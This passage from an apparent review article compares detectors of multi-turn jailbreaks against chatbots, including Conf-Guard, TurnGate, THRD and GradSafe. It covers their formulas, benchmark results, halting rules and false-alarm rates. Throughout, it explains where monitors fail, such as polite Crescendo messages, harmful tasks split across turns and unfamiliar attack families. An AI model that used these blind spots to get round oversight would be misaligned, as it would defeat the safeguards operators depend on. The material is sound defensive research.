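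Mariaccia and colleagues tested only single messages, so their results don't show which kind of model is better at following a conversation. They do show that specialized training risks teaching a detector the form of known attacks without teaching it what makes a request harmful. The detectors from Highflame and Zscaler could have the same weakness, since both companies tested them largely on kinds of attack that resembled the training data.

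### A language model as judge

*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts instead of training. A language model rates the current message from 1 to 5 for risk, which gives $R_i$. It also judges whether the conversation so far shows harmful intent, and whether the chatbot's last reply could help someone cause harm. The latter two judgments come from the previous turn. Each counts as 0 if the answer is no and as a fixed value $\gamma$ if it is yes. The score for turn $i$ is

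$$F_i = R_i + \frac{5-R_i}{4}\sqrt{\alpha J_h^2 + \beta J_r^2},$$

where $J_h$ is the judgment on the history, $J_r$ is the judgment on the reply, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The system adds a further penalty if the score has not fallen over three turns. Up to 2.0, the chatbot answers normally. Up to 3.5, it answers under stricter safety instructions. Above that, it refuses, and it then refuses everything else in the conversation.

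Suppose $\gamma$ is 2.4 and both weights are 0.5 (invented values). A message with a risk of 2 gets a normal answer if neither judgment raises an alarm. One alarm raises the score to 3.27, so the chatbot answers cautiously. Two alarms raise it to 3.8, and the chatbot refuses. The chatbot refuses a message with a risk of 4 whatever the history.

Ma and colleagues tested this on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. One attack method, X-Teaming, has several AI agents plan the conversation together, and the other, Tempest, searches through many possible conversations. Between 73% and 100% of attacks succeeded without a defense, and between 0.2% and 4.0% with it. They also removed parts of the system in a test of X-Teaming on Llama-3-8B:

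| Version | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defense | 86.7% |
| Rates only the current message | 33.3% |
| No judgment of the history | 26.1% |
| No rating of the current message | 25.4% |
| No judgment of the chatbot's replies | 17.1% |
| No permanent refusal | 5.2% |
| Full system | 1.6% |

Rating single messages stopped most attacks, and judging the history and the replies stopped nearly all of the rest. This supports reading the whole conversation, at least for a small model under this one attack. The order of the turns mattered much less. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the history in a test of Tempest, the attack success rate rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other.

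The system wrongly refused 12.4% of harmless prompts on Qwen and 18.8% on Llama, compared with 9.6% and 16.0% for the undefended models. But each prompt was tested alone, with no earlier or later messages, so the test couldn't measure how often an innocent person in a long conversation would trigger the permanent refusal.

These judgments are too slow for most live chats. They took about 15 seconds per turn with Qwen and 22 with Llama on one consumer graphics card, and reviewing the history took most of that time.

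*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains the chatbot's own model to make the judgment. Before each reply, the model reads through the conversation and lists any of eleven signs of manipulation, such as claims of authority or splitting up a task. It then makes the best case for the user being innocent and for the user being an attacker, and scores each from 1 to 10. It uses these to derive a risk from 1 to 5, then answers fully, answers within limits or declines. Considering both cases should make the model less likely to refuse as soon as a sensitive subject comes up.

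The training data included 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that were sensitive but harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the example judgments. Miah and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate those judgments, then rewarded it for accurate risk scores, correctly identified signs and suitable replies.

They tested it with seven attack methods and 120 harmful goals that they had kept out of training. On average, 14.5% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 74.9% against the original model and 31.4% against the next-best defense. Two of the methods were new to the model, and about a fifth of those attacks succeeded. It answered 93.3% of harmless but sensitive prompts, close to the original model's 93.0%. However, these too were single prompts.

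The model wrote an average of 251 tokens of reasoning before each reply in harmless conversations and 521 under attack. This makes every turn slower and more expensive, but the operator doesn't need a separate guard.

Miah and colleagues did not test a version that sees only the latest message, so the gain from reading history is unknown. Some of the improvement clearly doesn't depend on history, because AutoDAN-Turbo, which sends single prompts, achieved 38.3% of harmful goals within ten attempts, down from 90.8%.

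### When more context makes detection worse

Giving a detector more of the conversation can also make it less accurate. Albrethsen and colleagues ran three guard models and GPT-5 nano, a general model, on either the full history or the last five turns. Three of the four had a lower F1 score with the full history, including Llama Guard 4, which dropped from 0.51 to 0.42, and GPT-5 nano, which dropped from 0.65 to 0.58. Qwen3Guard scored 0.51 in both cases. The researchers suggest that harmless turns dilute the signs of an attack.

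In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. GradSafe calculates the gradient for answering a user's text with "Sure", which is how the model's internal settings would have to change to make that reply more likely. It then measures how closely this gradient matches the typical gradient for harmful requests. Sheta and colleagues applied GradSafe to groups of consecutive user messages and kept the highest score in each conversation.

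They compared attacks with 2,000 real WildChat conversations, using 537 jailbreaks written by people and 149 successful automated Crescendo attacks. The table gives the AUROC:

| User messages scored together | Human attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | Human attacks, Qwen2.5 7B | Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.810 | 0.561 | 0.502 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.573 | 0.305 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.555 | 0.301 |
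| All | 0.738 | 0.591 | 0.316 |

On Llama, scoring one message at a time worked best against the human attacks. The detector still checked every message in the conversation, so detection got worse because messages were scored together, not because more of them were checked. The difference was larger in conversations with at least seven user messages, where scoring single messages gave 0.862 and scoring the full history gave 0.741. On Qwen the order reversed, but no setting was much better than guessing.

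These results are compatible with the gains that Hu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues found, because their detectors learned or were instructed to look for relations between messages. GradSafe only receives a longer text than its developers intended, and guard models with weak training on long conversations may have a similar problem.

The choice of innocent conversations mattered even more than the amount of context. Scoring three messages together distinguished the human attacks from artificial innocent chats with an AUROC of 0.98. A threshold set on the artificial chats flagged 9% of them but 91% of the WildChat conversations.

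GradSafe did no better than guessing on single messages from Crescendo attacks, and with more context it usually rated the attacks as safer than ordinary chats. The user messages in these attacks were polite and formal, and rarely stated the harmful request. The harmful content typically appeared in the chatbot's replies, which the detector never reads because it is meant to act before the chatbot answers.

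## Can a session be stopped before the harmful answer appears?

A live detector has to decide turn by turn, without knowing how the conversation will end. Results for complete conversations don't show whether an alarm would have come in time. Hu and colleagues, for example, label a conversation a jailbreak if any reply contains harmful content, but remove only the last reply when they test their detector. The detector's input can therefore include an earlier harmful answer, so its 92.1% recall doesn't measure early detection. They define the alarm turn as the first turn when the risk reaches the threshold, but report accuracy only for whole conversations.

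### Continue or halt

Statisticians call this kind of decision a stopping problem. After each turn the detector either lets the conversation continue or halts it, and it can't take back an answer that the user has already seen. Let $p$ be the probability that showing the next answer would do harm, $c_m$ the cost of that harm and $c_f$ the cost of halting a harmless conversation. If the detector had only this one chance to act, halting would be the cheaper choice when

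$$p\,c_m > (1-p)\,c_f, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{c_f}{c_f+c_m}.$$

An operator who considers a harmful answer 19 times as bad as a wrongly halted conversation should therefore halt once $p$ exceeds 5%. In a real session, though, the detector can usually wait another turn for more evidence, which is dangerous only if the harmful answer might come in the meantime.

The risk of delaying the decision to stop a session depends on whether the detector judges the prompt or the answer. A detector that judges the prompt acts before the model starts writing. This avoids generating an answer that nobody will read, but the detector has to predict what the model would say. A detector that judges the answer checks the finished text before the user sees it. If the answer is harmless, the detector can let it through and check again at the next turn, so delaying the decision is much less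 risky. The drawback is that the user has to wait for the check and can't watch the answer appear word by word.

An operator can check both the user's message and the model's answer. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a design with three checks before the model answers, on the user's intent, claims made in the conversation and consistency between turns. If a message fails any of these, the model never receives it. A fourth check withholds the finished answer if it is harmful.

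### Turns to detection

The simplest measure of speed is turns to detection, the number of turns before the alarm. Counting from the start of the session can mislead, because an attacker may chat harmlessly for ten turns first. An alarm at turn 12 is quick if the first sign of misuse came at turn 11. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, recommends that monitors report the earliest point at which the harmful aim can be identified.

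For safety, the time left before the harmful answer matters more. Yan and colleagues call this the detection lead:

$$\text{Lead} = c - t_{\text{det}},$$

where $t_{\text{det}}$ is the turn of the first alarm and $c$ is the turn at which the chatbot first complies. They set $c$ at the first reply that at least two of three classifiers label harmful. An alarm at turn 4 in a conversation where the chatbot complies at turn 6 has a lead of 2. A lead of 0 is still in time, because their detector acts before the reply is written, but a lead of −1 is too late. An attack that never triggers an alarm has no lead, so the average has to be read together with recall.

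A score that needs several turns of evidence can't catch a fast attack. If each suspicious turn scores $s$, a CUSUM detector with allowance $k$ and alarm level $A$ needs at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{A}{s-k} \right\rceil$$

suspicious turns in a row, starting from zero. With the earlier example settings of $k = 0.1$ and $A = 1.0$, messages scoring 0.5 trigger the alarm on the third turn. Even a message with the maximum score of 1 can't trigger it alone. The successful Crescendo attacks in *PsychoPass* took only 3.3 turns on average. If the first turn is harmless and the harmful answer comes at turn 3, this detector's total is just 0.8 when it has to decide.

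Some attacks give a detector no time to accumulate suspicion. Hu and colleagues include conversations that are innocent except for one late adversarial message. In another type, which they call context narrowing, the last message asks the chatbot to turn an innocent discussion into harmful instructions. The detector needs the history to understand that message, but nothing earlier in the conversation is suspicious. The usual remedy is to add a second way to trigger an alarm, such as the direct path that Albrethsen and colleagues give the newest message, though each addition can also raise false alarms.

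Yan and colleagues try to detect attacks earlier by forecasting. When their CUSUM total is high but still below the alarm level, the system simulates how the conversation might continue. It runs eight simulations with user messages drawn at random from past attacks and eight with messages drawn at random from past innocent conversations. In each, a small network predicts how the chatbot's internal state would change over the next three turns. If the attack messages would raise the total much further than the innocent ones, the system sounds the alarm immediately.

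The average lead was between 1.06 and 1.20 turns on three benchmarks. Five guard models that checked each turn separately were late by an average of 0.07 to 0.89 turns. Without the simulations, the average lead on the main benchmark fell from 1.11 to 0.53 turns and recall from 88.7% to 75.4%. When the system simulated only attacks, with no innocent futures for comparison, false positives rose from 7.9% to 25.6%, presumably because many innocent conversations look dangerous when the system simulates the user turning hostile.

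### Conf-Guard's score and halting rule

Both accumulation and forecasting require someone to choose a threshold. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) uses past attacks to set one that guarantees, under certain assumptions, that a minimum share of future attacks will be stopped in time. The method is a form of conformal prediction, a family of statistical techniques that provide such guarantees for the output of almost any model.

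Conf-Guard gives the conversation a safety score after each turn, and a low score signals danger. One version of the score is the negative logarithm of the probability that an existing guard model assigns to a jailbreak. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. Another version measures how unusual the latest message or answer is. It is the negative of the average distance between the embedding of that message or answer and the five nearest embeddings in a collection of innocent turns. A third version adds these two scores.

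The halting rule is the same for every version. Let $s_t$ be the score at turn $t$ and $\lambda$ the threshold. Conf-Guard withholds the answer at the first turn where $s_t \le \lambda$ and ends the conversation. The last turn whose answer the user sees is therefore

$$\tau = \min\{t : s_t \le \lambda\} - 1,$$

or the final turn if the score never falls that low. The halt is in time if $\tau \le \tau_*$, where $\tau_*$ is the last turn before the first harmful answer. If that answer comes at turn 5, $\tau_*$ is 4.

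Conf-Guard can also run two rules side by side and halt when either raises an alarm, or only when both do. Halting on either alarm can only stop the session sooner, so the guarantee still holds. Requiring both alarms is riskier because an attack gets through if either rule misses it. For a 90% guarantee, each rule must then miss at most 5% of attacks, so that the combination misses at most 10%.

### Calibrating on past attacks

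To calibrate the threshold, the operator needs a set of past attacks labeled with the turn of the first harmful answer. An attack's critical value is the lowest score it reached up to and including that turn. Any threshold at or above this value would have stopped the attack in time. For example, if an attack scored 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 over four turns and the harmful answer came at turn 3, the critical value is 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 would halt the conversation only at turn 4, after the user had seen the answer.

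The operator sorts the critical values of all $n$ attacks from lowest to highest. For a guarantee of $\gamma$, the threshold is the value in position

$$h = \lceil (n+1)\gamma \rceil,$$

so that at least $h$ of the past attacks would have been stopped in time. These are the numbers for a 90% guarantee:

| Past attacks | $(n+1) \times 0.9$ | Must be stopped in time | Expected share of new attacks stopped |
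|---|---|---|---|
| 416 | 375.3 | 376 | 90.2% |
| 60 | 54.9 | 55 | 90.2% |
| 15 | 14.4 | 15 | 93.8% |
| 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 90.0% |
| 8 | 8.1 | 9 (impossible) | 100%, by halting every conversation |

With 15 past attacks, the threshold has to be high enough to catch the hardest one, so a single unusual attack can make Conf-Guard halt many innocent conversations. With fewer than nine, no finite threshold meets the requirement, so it halts every conversation before the first answer. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 past attacks, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99.

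The proof depends on ranks. If the new attack comes from the same source as the past ones, its critical value is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ positions when all the values are sorted together. The chance that it is among the lowest $h$ is therefore $h/(n+1)$, which is at least $\gamma$. This holds regardless of how good the score is, but a useless score can satisfy the guarantee only by halting a great many innocent conversations.

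The guarantee is also an average over the sets of past attacks that the operator might have collected, so the true protection with any one set can be lower. If attacks are independent and scores rarely tie, about 44% of possible sets of 60 attacks would give less than 90% protection, though only about 1% would give less than 80%. Operators who want to be confident about one particular threshold should therefore aim for more protection than they need.

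### What the guarantee assumes

Zhang and colleagues assume that past attack conversations and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. The turns within a conversation need not be exchangeable, so an attacker may adapt from one message to the next. The assumption would hold, for example, if the operator hired attackers at random from a fixed pool and the next attacker came from the same pool.

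Real attackers may use methods that didn't exist when the operator collected the data, or change their approach after learning what the detector blocks. To see how Conf-Guard handles unfamiliar attacks, Zhang and colleagues calibrated it on ten attack strategies and tested it on three others, including Crescendo. Protection met the promised level in most cases but fell short in some, for example when the score came from Llama Prompt Guard 2. This is fairly encouraging, but the same model wrote the attacks for both calibration and testing, so the new strategies may have resembled the old ones more than a real attacker's would. The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so it doesn't cover someone who tries again after a halt.

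### Machine-made and human attacks

Zhang and colleagues built two test sets by having one language model attack another over several turns. For a third, they took attack messages written by a human red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and had a model generate replies to them. They told the answering models to comply with the final harmful request, so that the results would mainly reflect the detector. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded at different false refusal rates, with Conf-Guard judging each answer before the user saw it:

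| Attacks | 1% false refusals | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-made, GPT models | 6.3% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Machine-made, Gemini models | 22.6% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 10.1% |
| Human red team | 75.3% | 47.2% | 36.0% | 19.1% |

At a 5% false refusal rate, nearly half of the human attacks succeeded. The test included only 89 human attacks, so the margin of error is about ±11 percentage points, but the gap is far too large to be explained by chance. GPT-5 also contributed to the GPT result, because it appears to have refused roughly a third of the attacks despite its instructions.

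A stronger guarantee of stopping attacks means refusing more innocent conversations. The thresholds that gave 5% false refusals correspond to guarantees of 97.0% and 85.5% on the two machine-made sets, but only 44.5% on the human attacks. Even at 15% false refusals, 19.1% of the human attacks got through, so a 90% guarantee against them would probably mean refusing more than 15% of innocent conversations. Zhang and colleagues advise operators to fix the guarantee in advance, based on how much risk they can accept. An operator who does this should measure the false refusal rate before switching the system on.

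Judging the model's answer helped mainly against attacks written by people. When Conf-Guard judged only the prompt, before the model wrote anything, 58.4% of the human attacks succeeded at a 5% false refusal rate, compared with 47.2% when it judged the answer. On the two machine-made sets, judging the prompt worked slightly better, with 2.4% and 11.5% of attacks succeeding. The attacking models probably stated their harmful requests more openly than the human red team did, since their instructions required the last message to be a jailbreak attempt.

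### Does the score need to accumulate?

Conf-Guard updates its score at every turn, but most versions of the score depend only on the latest turn. The unusualness measure is computed from that turn alone, and most of the guard models read only that turn. A single low enough score ends the session, but slightly low scores don't add up across turns. The results in the table come from combining the unusualness measure with WildGuard, a guard model that read one turn at a time.

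At 5% false refusals, WildGuard alone let through 3.8% of one set of 208 machine-made attacks and 13.0% of the other. The combination stopped only one more attack in each set. It helped more against the human attacks, reducing their success rate from 62.9% to 47.2%.

Giving a guard model the earlier turns of a conversation often made it worse at stopping attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested the one-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 with and without this history on six sets of conversations, having it judge either the prompt or the answer. At a 5% false refusal rate, history increased the share of successful attacks in nine of the twelve comparisons. The increase was largest for machine-made attacks. On the Gemini set in the table, success rose from 47.6% to 73.1% when the guard judged answers. On human attacks, history reduced the number of successful attacks by two or three in three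 of the four comparisons.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports the opposite result for a detector called JDPI. When JDPI received all the user's messages so far instead of only the newest, its recall rose from 93.7% to 95.8% and its false positive rate fell from 51.2% to 22.0%, which would still be far too high for most operators.

Conf-Guard's results show that accumulating risk across turns is unnecessary when the harmful answer is recognizable on its own and the detector can read it before the user does. This was usually true of the machine-made attacks, because the model had instructions to comply with an openly harmful final request. It isn't true when a user splits a harmful task across turns, because each answer might then pass a single-turn check.

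### The answer that completes the harm

Conf-Guard counts any halt before the harmful answer as a success, however early it comes. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a user asks about famous sports rivalries and then, at turn 2, about unorthodox methods that teams or fans have used to unsettle their opponents. The attacking model labeled the second question a jailbreak attempt, and Conf-Guard halted the session there. Four other guards did not halt it until turn 5, when the user asked how to spread private or invented information about a player. Halting at turn 2 was safer in this case, but a curious sports fan could have asked the same question.

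Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, try to avoid such early halts. They look for the closure turn, the first one at which the proposed answer, together with everything the chatbot has already said, would give a capable person enough information to carry out a harmful plan. If $h_{t-1}$ is the conversation so far, $q_t$ the new message, $\tilde r_t$ the proposed answer and $g$ the harmful goal, the closure turn is

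$$t^* = \min\{t : \mathrm{Suff}(h_{t-1}, q_t, \tilde r_t, g) = 1\},$$

where Suff equals 1 if the information is sufficient. If it never is, $t^*$ is infinite.

The closure turn depends on the bot's answers as well as the user's questions. Suppose a burglar asks a home-security bot a series of questions about one alarm model. The conversation reaches closure if the bot explains exactly how to disable that model, but it may never do so if the bot gives only general advice. A detector that processes only the user's messages can't distinguish between these two cases.

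Shen and colleagues built a detector called TurnGate from Qwen3-4B, a small language model. It reads the conversation and the proposed answer, then either passes the answer or blocks it and ends the conversation. They created 16,000 dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity to train and test it. For the harmful half, an automated attacker pursued 400 harmful goals, trying different lines of questioning and backing up when one failed. An automated evaluator that was given the goal marked the closure turn, whereas TurnGate has to infer the goal. The harmless half came from 400 harmless goals on similar subjects, with similar technical vocabulary.

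TurnGate first learned from examples labeled "pass" or "block" at each turn. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, then favored blocking at the closure turn and penalized early blocks, missed attacks and interruptions of innocent conversations. These are the main results:

| Detector | Blocked at closure | Blocked earlier | Missed | Innocent dialogues blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
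| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 16.0% |
| Same model, trained only on whole-conversation labels | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2, reading user messages only | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading everything | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% | 13.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% |

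The two guard models missed most of the attacks, although they received the whole conversation and the proposed answer. GPT-5.2 also missed most of them when it could read everything. Access to the answer is not enough, so most of TurnGate's advantage probably comes from training on dialogues with a marked closure turn. The main comparison doesn't include a version of TurnGate trained without the proposed answers, which would show how much those answers contribute.

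Reinforcement learning mainly made TurnGate more likely to block attacks, although Shen and colleagues credit it with more accurate timing. It reduced missed attacks by 20.2 percentage points, but 13.1 of those points became early blocks and only 7.1 became blocks at the right turn. It did not make TurnGate block many more innocent dialogues.

Whether early blocks should count as errors is debatable. Shen and colleagues give them partial credit in their main score. In an example on the project's website (*TurnGate*, 2026), a block at turn 2 earns half a point when closure comes at turn 4. TurnGate's scores imply that its early blocks came, on average, 46% of the way to closure. Stopping a real attacker early does no harm, and the share of innocent dialogues blocked already measures the harm to everyone else. An operator concerned only with safety could add the first two columns and conclude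 that TurnGate stopped 82.3% of attacks in time.

Waiting for closure also has a drawback. An attacker blocked at turn 6 keeps the first five answers and may need only one more piece of information, which might be available in a new session or from another source. The reason to wait is that a detector can't identify attackers with certainty, and until closure the user might be a student.

The test is smaller than 16,000 dialogues suggests. Shen and colleagues set aside 15% of the goals for testing, which leaves about 60 harmful goals with 20 dialogues each, and dialogues about the same goal tend to resemble one another. TurnGate also did much worse outside the subject it had trained on:

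| Trained on | Tested on | Missed attacks | Innocent dialogues blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 20.8% | 7.1% |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 50.3% | 13.7% |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 11.8% | 2.6% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 41.2% | 26.1% |

The share of missed attacks more than doubled in one direction and more than tripled in the other, though Shen and colleagues call the decline in performance moderate. The versions trained and tested on one subject also blocked far fewer innocent dialogues than the version trained on both, which blocked 16.6%. A bot with a narrow purpose might therefore do best with a detector trained on its own subject, if the operator can obtain enough realistic attacks to train it.

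## How far can the published results be trusted, and whom would a detector stop by mistake?

Corll's formula caught 90.8% of attacks and flagged 1.20% of innocent conversations. He also reports a precision of 81.5%, meaning that about four in five flagged conversations were attacks, and concludes that his phrase patterns are specific enough for everyday use. But precision depends on the share of conversations that are attacks, which was 5.5% in his test.

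### One attack in a thousand

If $\pi$ is the share of conversations that are attacks, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Suppose one conversation in a thousand is an attack. A million conversations then contain 1,000 attacks, of which the detector catches 908. It also flags 1.20% of the 999,000 innocent conversations, or 11,988. Precision is 908/(908 + 11,988), about 7%. The same detector gives very different results as attacks become rarer:

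| Share of conversations that are attacks | Precision | Innocent conversations flagged per attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% (Corll's test) | 81.5% | 0.2 |
| 2% (the invented lead bot) | 61% | 0.6 |
| 1% | 43% | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 7% | 13 |
| 0.01% | 0.8% | 132 |

For half of the flags to be correct at one attack per thousand, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

A detector that ranks inputs well can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. One detector in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, ranked injections above harmless inputs almost perfectly, but its precision (the share of flagged inputs that were injections) fell from 89% when one input in ten was an injection to 7% when one in a thousand was.

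Precision also depends on the kind of innocent traffic. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, assuming that 2% of sessions were attacks. The detector's precision was 11.7% when all the innocent sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were deliberately difficult cases.

Few studies measure how rare attacks are. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. Jailbreak phrases appeared in 0.43% of user messages, or 0.35% after a correction for false matches. Even if every genuine match came from a different conversation, only about 0.7% of conversations would contain one. The search missed attacks without familiar phrases, but the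 site also attracted people who wanted to test models. A sales bot is probably attacked less often, unless screenshots of it spread as they did in Watsonville.

### The people behind the false positives

Corll's formula wrongly flagged some role-play writers and people discussing AI, who are likely to use the same phrases again. A 1.20% false positive rate may therefore mean that most customers are never flagged while a few fiction writers are flagged nearly every time they use the chatbot.

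Zeng and colleagues measured how often phrase patterns like Corll's are right on real messages. They had a language model judge samples of the matches:

| What the pattern looks for | Genuine matches |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak phrases | 82.4% |
| False claims of authority | 39.1% |
| Insults to the chatbot | 30.0% |
| Aggressive demands | 16.5% |

The figure for authority claims is based on only 23 messages. The judge rejected matches in quotations, fiction, code and texts that users wanted translated. Many of the false "demands" came from people who had asked the model to classify something and answer yes or no. The relatively good result for jailbreak phrases is partly due to copying, since the 6,403 matches contained only 2,199 different texts.

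Quotations are a particular problem for security staff. An employee might paste a suspicious prompt into a chat, ask what it does and then ask a follow-up question. If the pasted text matches role confusion, Corll's formula blocks the conversation. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, treated exercises from security competitions as forbidden to test their monitor on realistic tasks. They stress that they don't think chatbots should refuse such exercises, but an operator who copied the rule would block students and professionals who practise hacking legally.

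Safeguards can also block scientists by mistake. In August 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. The company continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can serve research or do harm.

A running score can also count frustration as evidence of an attack. In conversations with at least twelve user messages, Zeng and colleagues found insults, threats and similar language in 0.53% of second messages and 1.25% of twelfth messages. Hostile language of any kind appeared in 3.16% of messages sent after the chatbot had apologized, compared with 1.66% of other messages. Jailbreak phrases and other forms of pressure were most common in the opening message. The patterns for insults are imprecise, but the trend suggests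 growing anger is a poor sign of slow misuse. A detector that added up rude messages would penalize customers the bot had failed to help.

Drift scores add people who simply change the subject, like the visitor with the birthday invitation.

### Thresholds that fail on real messages

Developers often set a detector's threshold on tidy example prompts and assume that its false positive rate will stay the same in use. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Beyond AUROC* with four detectors that examine a chatbot model's internal activity. They set the thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then used the same thresholds on harmless prompts from real users.

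The table shows the results for one detector, MTK, on four chatbot models. The last three columns use thresholds set on real prompts and average over twelve families of jailbreak:

| Chatbot model | Real prompts flagged, threshold from Dolly | AUROC | Attacks caught, 5% target | Attacks caught, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
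| Mistral | 27.2% | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% |

With thresholds from Dolly, MTK flagged two to five times as many real prompts as intended. The thresholds came from only 200 prompts, so chance alone could have raised the false-positive rate to about 9%, but every figure in the table is higher than that. Setting the threshold on real prompts brought false positives back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK then missed many more attacks. On Llama-2, for example, the share caught fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. With a 1% false-positive target, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

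A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks if its threshold is slightly too high. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of the attacks while flagging 5.4% of harmless prompts. With a slightly lower threshold, it caught all of the attacks and flagged 7.6% of harmless prompts. These rates are for single prompts, so false positives would accumulate over a long conversation.

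Mishra and colleagues found an even larger gap for whole sessions. They set thresholds to catch 90% of the attacks in their larger artificial benchmark, then applied them to 1,000 innocent chats from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations that users shared. CRA-Net flagged 80% of the chats, and the variant trained to ignore the type of attack flagged all of them. They therefore recommend setting the threshold on innocent chats instead. Their results from an earlier test are harder to use, because the variant's false positive rate at the same threshold is 0% in the text but 60% in the table.

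### Benchmarks that give away the answer

A detector can also do well in a test by picking up a difference unrelated to misuse. Mishra and colleagues show this with 1,800 conversations from CoSafe, a public collection for testing chatbot safety. All 750 gradual attacks have three user messages, and all 1,050 comparison cases have one, so counting messages separates the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. A drift score benefits almost as much, because a conversation with only one message cannot drift.

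Mishra and colleagues' default mix of signals scored 0.9999 on CoSafe, but 0.083 on the same attacks when the innocent chats were as long as the attacks. The threshold from CoSafe flagged all 120 innocent chats in a separate check. Mishra and colleagues identify the flaw themselves and don't base their main claims on CoSafe.

Another defect of the comparison cases is that many are direct attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, made no mistakes on the test sessions in Mishra and colleagues' own benchmark, but its AUROC on CoSafe was only 0.659 when it judged the full transcripts. It probably recognized many of the direct attacks as attacks, which is an error under the CoSafe labels.

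One remedy is to give attacks and innocent conversations the same number of turns, and another is to write a harmless twin for each attack, with the same subject and style but no harmful aim. Mishra and colleagues did both in their benchmark, so a detector could not succeed by counting messages or recognizing a dangerous-sounding topic. Twins can introduce new differences, though, as the benchmark's sessions about famous scientists did. Equal length also doesn't help if the attacks and innocent conversations come from different sources. The 750 attacks came from CoSafe and the innocent chats from ShareGPT, so a detector could have learned each collection's writing style.

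Templates give detectors another shortcut. The first version of the benchmark built its 1,200 sessions from 75 short templates, and the most common user message appeared 200 times. Mishra and colleagues then had a language model write eight paraphrases of each template. When CRA-Net was retrained and tested on the new wording, its AUROC for attacks that split up a harmful task fell from 0.959 to 0.417. It had apparently relied on particular phrases, or on patterns they produced in its input signals.

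The attacks that Corll assembled lack the natural flow of a real attempt. His innocent conversations were real, but he kept only those with an automatic non-toxic label on every turn. This probably removed some of the heated or explicit conversations that are hard for a detector to classify. He writes that he tuned the formula on one part of the data and tested it on a separate fifth, but he gives the same counts, 588 attacks and 10,066 innocent conversations, for both the tuning and the final test. So the 90.8% may come partly from conversations he used to choose the settings.

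Simulated innocent users can also be too well behaved. Zhang and colleagues generated innocent conversations by telling a language model to ask clear, concise questions and never to repeat or paraphrase an earlier message. Real customers repeat and rephrase their questions when a bot misunderstands them. Generated attacks may be unrealistic too, and Conf-Guard stopped far fewer of the attacks written by people.

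### Attacks of an unfamiliar kind

An operator also needs to know how a detector handles attacks that its developers didn't anticipate. A leave-one-family-out test estimates this by removing one type of attack from the training data and then testing the detector on that type. Mishra and colleagues did this for all five types in their larger benchmark. They compared CRA-Net with the variant that hides the type of attack and another that makes its internal statistics similar across types:

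| Type left out of training | CRA-Net | Hides the type | Similar statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up a harmful task | 0.339 | 0.259 | 0.462 |
| Wearing down refusals | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.927 |
| Collecting facts about a person | 0.418 | 0.511 | 0.340 |
| Role-play | 0.745 | 0.705 | 0.984 |
| Padding | 0.636 | 0.762 | 0.461 |
| Average AUROC | 0.628 | 0.647 | 0.635 |

With a stronger setting for hiding the type, the average fell to 0.465, worse than guessing. The detectors recognized attempts to wear down refusals without training on them, probably because softening refusals look alike on any subject. But they usually ranked sessions that split up a harmful task as safer than innocent ones, which is a serious weakness because that type of misuse most needs a session-level detector.

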